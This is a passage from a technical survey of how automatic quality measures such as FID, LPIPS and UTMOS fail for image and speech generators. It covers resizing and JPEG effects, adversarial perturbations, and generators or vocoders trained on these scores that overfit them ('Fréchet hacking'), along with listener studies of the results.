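| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Resizing the generated images with a different program from the one used for the real photographs can more than double FID, even though the generator is unchanged. This can happen when a developer downloads precomputed statistics for the photographs. Resizing both sets with the same method removes most of the problem. Cruder methods then give slightly better scores, probably because they remove detail that differs between the two sets.

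How the training photographs are resized also affects the score. Parmar and colleagues shrank the photographs in different ways, trained a StyleGAN2 generator on each version and scored it against that version. FID was worse with careful shrinking (6.21) than with no averaging (4.82). They suspect that the carefully shrunk photographs are harder to imitate because they keep more detail, which would mean that the generator with better training data got the worse score.

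Compression had an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved real portraits, 256 pixels wide, as JPEG files at PIL's default quality of 75. They describe the JPEGs as indistinguishable to the eye from the uncompressed originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 21. Portraits generated by StyleGAN2 scored about 3, so by this measure they were closer to the real photographs than the compressed copies were.

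Compression can improve the score too. A generator trained on church photographs stored as JPEG files at quality 75 had an FID of 4.00 when the researchers saved its pictures without loss, and 3.48 when they compressed them slightly. The generator had learned to reproduce only some of the traces of compression, and compressing its pictures added more. FID measured a real difference between the two sets of files, but viewers have no reason to care about it.

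Parmar and colleagues released the program clean-fid, which resizes every image in the same careful way and comes with statistics for common collections. They also recommend lossless PNG files for new collections. Both steps make scores easier to compare, but they help little with an old collection that exists only as JPEG files, where a developer can still improve the score by half a point by compressing the output.

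### Shifts and barely visible changes

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it works best when the two pictures line up exactly. To find out whether people notice small shifts, Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first showed 30 people pairs of pictures, 256 pixels wide, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 93% of identical pairs, 81% of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 56% of pairs with a two-pixel shift.

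The figure was only 27% at five pixels, so viewers can notice shifts of that size. Bhardwaj and colleagues had assumed that shifts of up to five pixels would not change viewers' answers on BAPPS. That may still be true, because a viewer can notice a shift and still give the same answer about which of two damaged copies looks closer to the original.

Ghildyal and Liu then shifted the damaged pictures in BAPPS by one pixel. The shift reversed LPIPS's choice in about 3% of comparisons at a width of 256 pixels and 7% at 64 pixels. They built a version of LPIPS that smooths the features before the network shrinks them, much as careful resizing smooths a picture before shrinking it. With this version, the choice changed in under 1% of comparisons at 256 pixels and about 3.5% at 64 pixels, and agreement with viewers was almost as high as with the original LPIPS.

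A computer can also search for the small changes that move a score most. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, showed that such a search defeats LPIPS in both directions. It found pairs of pictures that look alike but have a large distance, and pairs that look completely different but have a small one. Their defence, E-LPIPS, is the average

E[ d(T(x), T(y)) ],

where d is a slightly modified LPIPS distance and T is a random combination of shifts, flips, shrinking and changes of colour and brightness, the same for both pictures. A pattern that depends on the exact arrangement of pixels loses most of its effect when the arrangement keeps changing. E-LPIPS agreed with viewers 69.2% of the time on BAPPS, between the 68.7% and 70.1% of two ordinary versions.

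Later tests showed that the defences were incomplete. For *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took comparisons in which LPIPS matched a unanimous vote and made barely visible changes to the winning picture. These changes reversed the LPIPS ranking in most cases, even when they altered a single pixel. Changes designed against LPIPS also reversed some rankings by E-LPIPS and by the shift-tolerant version. PIM had been the most robust to shifts but was among the measures most affected. E-LPIPS resists deliberate changes better than LPIPS, but its ranking changed more often after a one-pixel shift. Developers therefore have to test separately for sensitivity to shifts and to deliberate changes.

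More recent defences retrain the encoder on pictures that contain such changes, or limit how much its output can shift when a picture changes slightly. The 2025 paper *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses the first approach, starting from CLIP encoders already trained to resist manipulation. It also notes that robust training usually reduces accuracy to some extent.

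Set distances have the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs too slightly for people to see, and this raised their FID against the originals from 0 to about 7,900. FID was harder to manipulate when they replaced Inception-v3 with a version trained to resist such changes.

Cameras and ordinary software will almost never produce these patterns by chance, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often LPIPS or FID goes wrong in normal use. They matter when somebody gains from fooling the measure, for example by getting a copyrighted picture past an automatic filter. They also matter when a generator is trained on the score, because training searches for changes that affect the score, even if nobody intends to cheat.

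### Graded damage and human ratings

In other experiments, researchers make pictures visibly worse and check whether the score gets worse too. Gallegati and colleagues did this in their May 2026 paper on APEX, using everyday photographs, portraits, chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and satellite images. They damaged the pictures with noise, blur, lower resolution, JPEG compression, colour shifts and changes to a compressed internal representation of the picture, each at five strengths. People saw each damaged picture next to its original and rated how different it looked, from 1 to 5. The 900 ratings covered 142 of the 150 combinations of picture type, damage and strength, usually with about four ratings each.

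A second test used 2,982 pictures from ten generator settings. People had already rated the pictures for quality and for fit to the prompt. The table shows rank correlations with these ratings, signed so that higher is better.

| Measure | Encoder | Damaged pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | 0.847 | 0.371 |
| KID | Inception-v3 | 0.807 | 0.126 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 0.804 | 0.626 |
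| APEX | CLIP | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| MMD | DINOv2 | 0.649 | 0.707 |
| APEX | DINOv2 | 0.812 | 0.705 |
| LPIPS | AlexNet | 0.922 | 0.747 |

On damaged pictures, FID did slightly better than APEX. This need not contradict the tests by Jayasumana and colleagues, in which FID scores improved as the damage increased, because those reversals came at the milder levels. The correlation here covers everything from almost invisible damage to pictures that are hard to recognise, and a measure can misorder neighbouring mild levels and still reach 0.85 over that range. LPIPS did much better because it could compare each picture with its own original.

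On generated pictures, the encoder mattered far more than the formula. Switching from MMD to APEX's distance changed the correlation by less than 0.01 with either CLIP or DINOv2. On damaged pictures with DINOv2, however, APEX's distance raised the correlation from 0.649 to 0.812.

The correlations for generated pictures are uncertain because they come from only 20 groups, and every picture appears in three of them. Even if the groups were independent, the approximate 95% intervals would be −0.09 to 0.70 for FID and 0.38 to 0.87 for APEX with DINOv2. Generated pictures have no original, so Gallegati and colleagues calculated LPIPS by pairing each one with an unrelated photograph. LPIPS still had the highest correlation, although distance from an unrelated photograph cannot reflect much about how well a hand or a face is drawn. Something simple, such as contrast or the amount of texture, may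 therefore explain a good part of the agreement for every measure in this test.

Gallegati and colleagues also tested whether each measure could be used to distinguish damage from chance differences between samples. They compared undamaged samples of 1,000 pictures with each other and counted damage as detected when its average score exceeded 95% of those comparisons. CMMD and APEX with CLIP detected 97% of cases, APEX with DINOv2 93% and FID 87%. The small sample size gave an FID of 59 even between two undamaged samples of everyday photographs, which makes mild damage harder to detect. The test used no human ratings, so some of the missed damage may have been invisible to people as well.

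### Real speakers with low predicted naturalness

The simplest way to check a speech measure is to test it on recordings of real people. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler TTS?* (Sanchez and King, 2025) ran this check on UTMOS before using it on synthetic speech. The study aimed to recreate the voices of people with dysarthria, a disorder in which weakened muscles make speech slow and slurred. Its generator, Parler-TTS, takes a written description of the voice it should produce.

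Sanchez and King used UTMOS to score natural recordings of 22 speakers with dysarthria and 22 healthy audiobook readers. Speech therapists had rated how imprecise the dysarthric speakers' consonants were. UTMOS generally gave these speakers less than 3 out of 5, even those who were fairly easy to understand. These scores are plainly wrong if "natural" means that a person is speaking. Sanchez and King decided not to use UTMOS on their synthetic voices and listened to the output themselves. A speaker-recognition network did much better. It rated recordings of the same person about equally similar in both groups, so unfamiliar speech does not make every network fail.

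The comparison doesn't isolate dysarthria, though. The healthy speakers came from a different collection, weren't matched by age, and were all reading audiobooks, while some of the dysarthric speech was spontaneous. Differences in age, equipment or speaking style could also have lowered the scores. Ordinary listeners didn't rate the recordings either. UTMOS predicts listeners' ratings, and listeners might also give slurred speech a low mark for naturalness. If so, the problem would be with asking them about naturalness. A cleaner test would match the groups by age, record them saying the same sentences on the same equipment, and have listeners rate both.

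The 2026 study of acoustic and prosodic perturbations came closer to a controlled test of the recording channel because listeners rated speech degraded in known ways. One predictor scored heavily compressed MP3 speech far higher than listeners did, so unfamiliar sound does not always lower a predicted score.

The evidence on language is less controlled. The entropy of wav2vec correlated much more weakly with ratings in French than in English, but the speakers, sentences and synthesisers also differed. Recording bilingual speakers reading equivalent sentences in both languages would remove most of these differences. Accent could be tested the same way, using speakers who can switch between two accents.

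### Tracing a failure to its cause

A surprising score can have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | How to notice it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong encoder | FID improves when the share of "seat belt" images is right | The ranking changes with an encoder that did not learn ImageNet's labels | Use CLIP or DINOv2. This exposed the class matching, but DINOv2 failed to predict preferences among recent text-to-image generators |
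| Ignored detail | A MOS predictor gives clear gibberish a good score | Adding more and more of a fault to good samples hardly changes the score | Add a measure that responds to the fault. This works only for faults the developer has thought of |
| Preprocessing | Resizing or JPEG compression changes FID | Real images score badly against copies of themselves that have been through the developer's own software | Use clean-fid and lossless files, and a shift-tolerant LPIPS for misaligned pictures. These work well for the problems they target |
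| Unfamiliar content | UTMOS gives real speakers with dysarthria low scores | Genuine recordings of the same kind score badly | Compare with suitable real speech, or collect new ratings. Both help, but neither guarantees agreement |

Preprocessing is worth checking first because the test takes minutes and needs no viewers. The encoder is most suspect when two generators differ in design or training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and spotting outright failures, and say that small changes in settings that improve FID usually improve the images too. They base this partly on the experience of people who had trained more than 10,000 generators. They advise confirming any other improvement in FID with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet.

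A low score can also have more than one cause. A child's voice recorded in a noisy classroom may get a low predicted MOS because of the voice, the noise or both. Researchers can test how much the noise alone can lower the score by adding it to a clean recording of an adult and comparing the scores before and after.

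## Generators trained to improve the measure

A measure can rank existing generators well and still mislead developers who use it to choose or train new ones. Suppose a generator's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Among 100 such generators, the one with the best score will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but only about 1.8 of those points come from quality and the rest come from error. The generator with the highest quality would on average be about 2.5 points above the mean in quality.

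Selecting a generator by its score exaggerates progress, but it still finds a good generator. Training a generator to raise its score can do more harm because the generator can produce output unlike anything on which researchers tested the measure. A measure that increases with fine detail may rank existing generators well, but a generator trained to raise that score might add fine noise. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistic tends to become less informative once people make it a target.

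### Lower FIDs than real photographs

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation photographs, which developers keep separate from the training photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets and got an FID of 1.68. When they scored published generators the same way, MAR-H (1.56), REPA-E (1.17) and BAR-L (1.01) all got lower, and so better, scores than the real photographs, although people can still tell such generated pictures from real ones.

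A generator can get an FID below 1.68 without any trick. The validation photographs are a separate sample, so chance differences alone give them a positive FID, whereas the generators learned from the same photographs that FID uses as its reference. The sample-size bias is also smaller for a generator whose images have less varied features. But developers have been choosing designs and settings by FID for nearly a decade, which probably explains some of the generators' advantage.

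### Training on the Fréchet distance

The means and covariances in the FID formula change smoothly when a picture changes, so a computer can in principle calculate how to adjust a generator's weights to lower its FID. But a reliable estimate of FID needs about 50,000 pictures, while one training step typically uses about 1,000 or fewer. Calculating the adjustment from all 50,000 at every step would take far too much computation.

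Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from many pictures but calculates the adjustment from only a few:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the real photographs' features once.
2. Generate a batch of 1,024 pictures and extract their features.
3. Combine these with the features of earlier pictures to estimate the generator's mean and covariance.
4. Calculate the Fréchet distance from the real photographs.
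5. Adjust the generator to lower this distance, treating the earlier features as fixed numbers.

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in real photographs and 0.5 in the generator's recent pictures. The adjustment makes the generator produce slightly lower values, and the average moves towards 0.3 as it generates new batches.

For step 3, the software can store the features of recent pictures in a queue. It can also keep a running average of the features,

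m_new = β m_old + (1 − β) m_batch,

and another of their products, which together give the covariance. Yang and colleagues usually set β to 0.999, so each new batch contributes 0.1% to the estimate.

They tested these options on the smallest version of pMF, a generator that makes a picture in one step. Its FID was 3.31 before the extra training. Estimating the distance from the current batch alone worsened it to 3.84, but using a queue of 50,000 pictures lowered it to 0.89, and using the running averages lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 gave 1.22, because many of its features came from outdated versions of the generator. The largest pMF's FID fell from 2.29 to 0.72.

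FD-loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT normally refines a picture over 50 steps. When a large version was limited to one step, its FID was 292 and the pictures were not recognisable. After training with FD-loss, its one-step FID was 0.77.

### Training with newer encoders

FD-loss works with any encoder, but Fréchet distances from different encoders have very different scales. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the one that real validation photographs get:

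ratio = FD(generated, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs).

They average this ratio over six encoders: Inception-v3, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer classifier) and SigLIP2 (which, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text). Real validation photographs score exactly 1. The table shows the smallest pMF after training with different encoders. None of these versions was trained with CLIP, so the CLIP ratio is a partly independent check.

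| Encoder used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training with DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse than it was at the start, but improved the CLIP ratio much more than training with Inception-v3 did. Yang and colleagues also found that objects in these pictures had better structure. They support this with sample pictures, not with viewers' votes.

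A ratio of 2 means that the squared distance between features is twice as large, not that the pictures look twice as bad. A few encoders can also dominate the average ratio; for example, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for 73% of the total after training with Inception-v3. The ratio compares only means and covariances. Yang and colleagues present it as a more robust automatic measure than FID, not as a replacement for human judgement.

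### Viewers' votes on the trained generators

Yang and colleagues then asked 17 people to compare the generators they had trained with SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together. For each vote, a viewer saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The viewers cast 2,929 votes.

In all three families of generator, viewers preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. In the JiT family, the original runs its network up to 200 times per picture, while the FD-loss version runs it once. Viewers still preferred real photographs to the best generator tested, a pMF with an FID of 0.77.

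These votes are good evidence that training on a set distance can improve pictures. The largest pMF doesn't seem to have improved by leaving out kinds of picture, because its recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68, close to the 0.66 of real validation photographs. However, the original generators may not have been at their best, because Yang and colleagues ran every generator with the settings that gave it the lowest FID. Stein and colleagues' viewers had found one generator more convincing at a guidance strength that made its FID much worse.

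The study also does not show whether training with the newer encoders produces better pictures but worse FIDs. Viewers did not compare versions trained with different encoders, and the versions they saw had excellent FIDs.

### Fréchet hacking

Training too hard on these scores can visibly damage the pictures. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained the smallest pMF on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and its Inception Score rose from 255 to 660, although real validation photographs score only 232. The pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The average of the six ratios did worsen, rising from 13.70 to 50.66.

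Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use the term Fréchet hacking for cases where the distance used in training keeps falling while visual quality and the distances computed with other encoders stop improving or get worse. To demonstrate it, they left the smallest pMF generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every picture. The best pattern left clearly visible specks and fine lines but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

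Gao and colleagues saw something similar during ordinary training of a small JiT with Inception-v3. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the model's Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. The worse CLIP ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that viewers would have preferred the earlier version.

Yang and colleagues' results for the same small JiT suggest that the damage can outweigh the benefit. Training with Inception-v3 lowered its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised the average of the six ratios from 15.65 to 22.48. Some of that rise may come from using one step, because the original model was scored with 50. Adding SigLIP2 and MAE to the training lowered the average to 5.53, still with one step.

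### An encoder that learns during training

A fixed encoder always misses the same flaws, so a generator can learn to exploit them during training. Gao and colleagues' remedy, called AdvFD, adds an encoder that keeps changing. It starts as a copy of Inception-v3 and works alongside the three fixed encoders, SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE. Training alternates between adjusting the generator to reduce the distances and adjusting the new encoder to increase its own distance. The new encoder is thus continually trained to detect the remaining differences between real and generated pictures, much like the second network in a GAN.

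Without a safeguard, the encoder could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a large number. Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which means transforming them so that real pictures' features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures, and a mean of 1 in generated ones. After whitening, the gap between the means is 0.5. If the encoder doubles all its outputs, the gap grows to 2, but the standard deviation grows to 4, so the whitened gap is still 0.5. When the researchers left out whitening, FID rose to 10.69 and the pictures became much worse.

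The table shows results for the small JiT after several kinds of training. The last column averages the ratios for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which no version used during training.

| Training | FID | Average of six ratios | Average of three unused encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, as much computing time as AdvFD | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss with the extra encoder frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
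| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

AdvFD was best on every score, and the frozen version shows that the improvement came from updating the encoder during training. The longer FD-loss run may have become unstable, so it is not a clear case of Fréchet hacking. Its FID also got worse, even though Inception-v3 was one of its training encoders.

AdvFD's advantage on the unused encoders was large for JiT but small for pMF. For the largest version of each model, AdvFD lowered the average ratio on these encoders from 4.44 to 2.93 for JiT and from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF.

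Gao and colleagues report no test with human viewers. They judge quality from sample pictures and from the other encoders, which are also proxies for human judgement. CLIP can reveal that a generator has exploited Inception-v3, but a flaw that neither encoder detects, such as a slightly wrong reflection, would not affect either score. An encoder left out of training also stops being an independent check once developers use it to choose settings. For JiT, Gao and colleagues used the weight for the new encoder's distance that gave the best results on the three encoders left out of training. If they chose it for that reason, those results are slightly too favourable.

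### Vocoders trained on speech features

Speech researchers have better evidence from listeners, including both successes and failures. In one success, *RAF*, Lee and Choi (2026) trained vocoders, the programs that turn a spectrogram into a waveform as the last stage of many speech synthesisers.

For each recording, RAF measures the distance between the real and generated waveforms with WavLM features, HuBERT features and spectrograms at several resolutions. A second network scores both waveforms and learns to make the differences between its scores match these three distances. The vocoder then learns to reduce the score differences, so it is trained on an approximation of the distances rather than on the distances themselves.

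Native speakers compared the output with the original recordings and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. Thirty rated English audiobooks, and 20 rated Korean speech recorded in real rooms, which the vocoder had not been trained on.

| Recordings | English audiobooks | Korean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4.80 | 4.85 |
| Vocoder with ordinary GAN training | 4.53 | 3.82 |
| Vocoder trained with RAF | 4.59 | 4.32 |

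Both improvements were statistically significant, and the one for Korean was large. Yet the UTMOS score for the Korean recordings was almost the same with ordinary training (1.297) as with RAF (1.294). PESQ, which compares each recording with its original, rose from 2.92 to 3.31.

The listening test compared two complete training methods, so the feature distances may not account for all of the improvement. RAF also uses longer pieces of audio and a penalty that stabilises training. When Lee and Choi removed WavLM and HuBERT in a shorter experiment, UTMOS fell from 3.52 to 2.87, but PESQ rose from 3.49 to 3.67. Nobody rated those recordings, so it is unclear which score listeners would have agreed with.

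### Clearer words and a flatter voice

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, had the opposite result with a Korean voice for call centres. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces several versions of a sentence and learns to favour those with a higher reward. The reward combined the character error rate of a speech recogniser with the average cross-entropy per token from the recogniser Whisper:

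R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ),

where U_c and U_ℓ convert the error rate and the cross-entropy to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 being best. If U_c is 0.9 and U_ℓ is 0.5, the reward is 0.68. The formula penalises a low value on either part, so the generator cannot ignore one of them.

Twenty-seven people then cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes to Elo scores.

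| Version | Character error rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| Trained on recogniser scores | 2.20% | 754 |
| Trained on recogniser scores and similarity to the speaker | 42.63% | 879 |
| Trained on human choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| Trained on human choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| Trained on human choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

Training on the speech recogniser's scores made the words easier for it to recognise but gave the voice the lowest Elo score of the nine systems. The Elo formula implies that listeners would prefer the original version about 91% of the time. The trained voice varied less in pitch and sounded nearly monotonous. Listeners were asked only about pitch and flow, and might have been less critical if also asked about clarity.

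Rewarding similarity to the speaker as well did not solve the problem. The voice often continued past the end of the text, which helps explain the error rate of 42.63%.

Shin and colleagues also trained directly on human choices, using 200 new pairs of recordings in each of three rounds. Listeners preferred the voices from all three rounds to the voice trained on recogniser scores by a wide margin. Only the round 2 voice beat the original. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, which is too small a margin to be certain with so few votes.

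This result probably differs from Lee and Choi's in large part because the scores penalise different faults. RAF compares each waveform with a real recording of the same speech, so a flattened melody would increase the distance. A recogniser can transcribe a monotonous sentence correctly, so the reward did not penalise the Korean voice for losing its melody.

### Exaggerating what the reward favours

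A reward network trained on examples of good speech can fail in a similar way. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), the network learned from experts who spoke slowly for older listeners. The generator trained on this reward exaggerated their slow pace, inserting too many pauses and stretching out its speech, and older adults gave it one of the lowest MOS results in the test. A revised reward network reduced the problem, and further training with more text raised the MOS significantly.

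Asking listeners separate questions makes such failures easier to find. *RRPO* (2025), a study of emotional speech, tests for them by having listeners rate both emotion and naturalness. An angry voice that no longer sounds human could score well on emotion but not on naturalness.

### MOS predictors as training targets

MOS predictors provide only indirect human feedback when used as rewards, although they may seem safer than other measures because they are trained on listeners' ratings. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses UTMOS as the reward for a speech generator, so its human feedback consists of the old ratings on which UTMOS was trained.

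Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tested how far speech can deteriorate without lowering its UTMOS score. They altered 30 clean recordings step by step to move them away from the originals while keeping the score high. When they adjusted the waveform directly, the first step added strong white noise and the score dropped sharply. Later steps made tiny changes to the noise until the score recovered, although the recording was still badly damaged.

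Huang and Toda assessed the damage with PESQ and by listening themselves. Their test with 14 listeners covered only the opposite attack, which tries to lower UTMOS without harming the sound. That attack never fully succeeded, since listeners rated every altered version below the originals. In the same test, PESQ had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings across systems, so it is a reasonable measure of the damage from the other attack. Huang and Toda conclude that UTMOS may be particularly unreliable as a training target, but that this does not rule out using it to evaluate finished systems.

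In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) ran the same attack five times on each of four MOS predictors. A small network learned to alter a codec's features by a fixed amount to raise the predicted MOS. They counted a recording as hacked if its score rose by more than 0.3 and at least one of four other measures, such as word error rate, got clearly worse. They measured these changes against the codec's unaltered output because the codec alone can change the score.

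| MOS predictor | Recordings hacked | Average rise in predicted MOS |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 14% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 0.14 |

UTMOS did best against this attack but had failed against Huang and Toda's, which was much stronger. Theirs used the predictor's internal calculations, while this one used only the predicted scores. When Alavi and Williamson used the stronger kind of attack on SSL-MOS, it succeeded on nearly every recording. A low rate in the table is therefore more reassuring for reinforcement learning, which also needs only the scores, than for training that calculates its adjustments through the predictor.

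They also trained a small speech-enhancement network on SSL-MOS scores. Its predicted MOS rose by 0.26, but its PESQ fell by 0.23 on average, with large differences between the three runs. Among other MOS predictors, NISQA scores rose by 0.34 and UTMOS scores by 0.02, while DNSMOS scores fell by 0.08. A developer who checked the result with NISQA would have concluded that the training had worked. They ran no listening test, so the size of any audible loss is unknown.

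Programs trained to raise PESQ can also score well and sound bad, even though PESQ is a fixed formula and not a trained network. Alavi and Williamson cite the "PESQetarian", a 2024 speech enhancement program trained to raise PESQ. It reached an excellent PESQ score of 3.82 but did very poorly in a listening test.

Alavi and Williamson tried to repair SSL-MOS by training it to score hacked recordings below the unaltered ones. An enhancement network trained on the repaired predictor gained just as much predicted MOS, and its PESQ fell by only 0.03. Random alterations worked at least as well as hacked recordings, so developers do not need to build an attacker. But the repair weakened the predictor's agreement with listeners on unfamiliar kinds of speech, where its average rank correlation across systems fell from 0.73 to 0.64 with hacked recordings and to 0.70 with random alterations.
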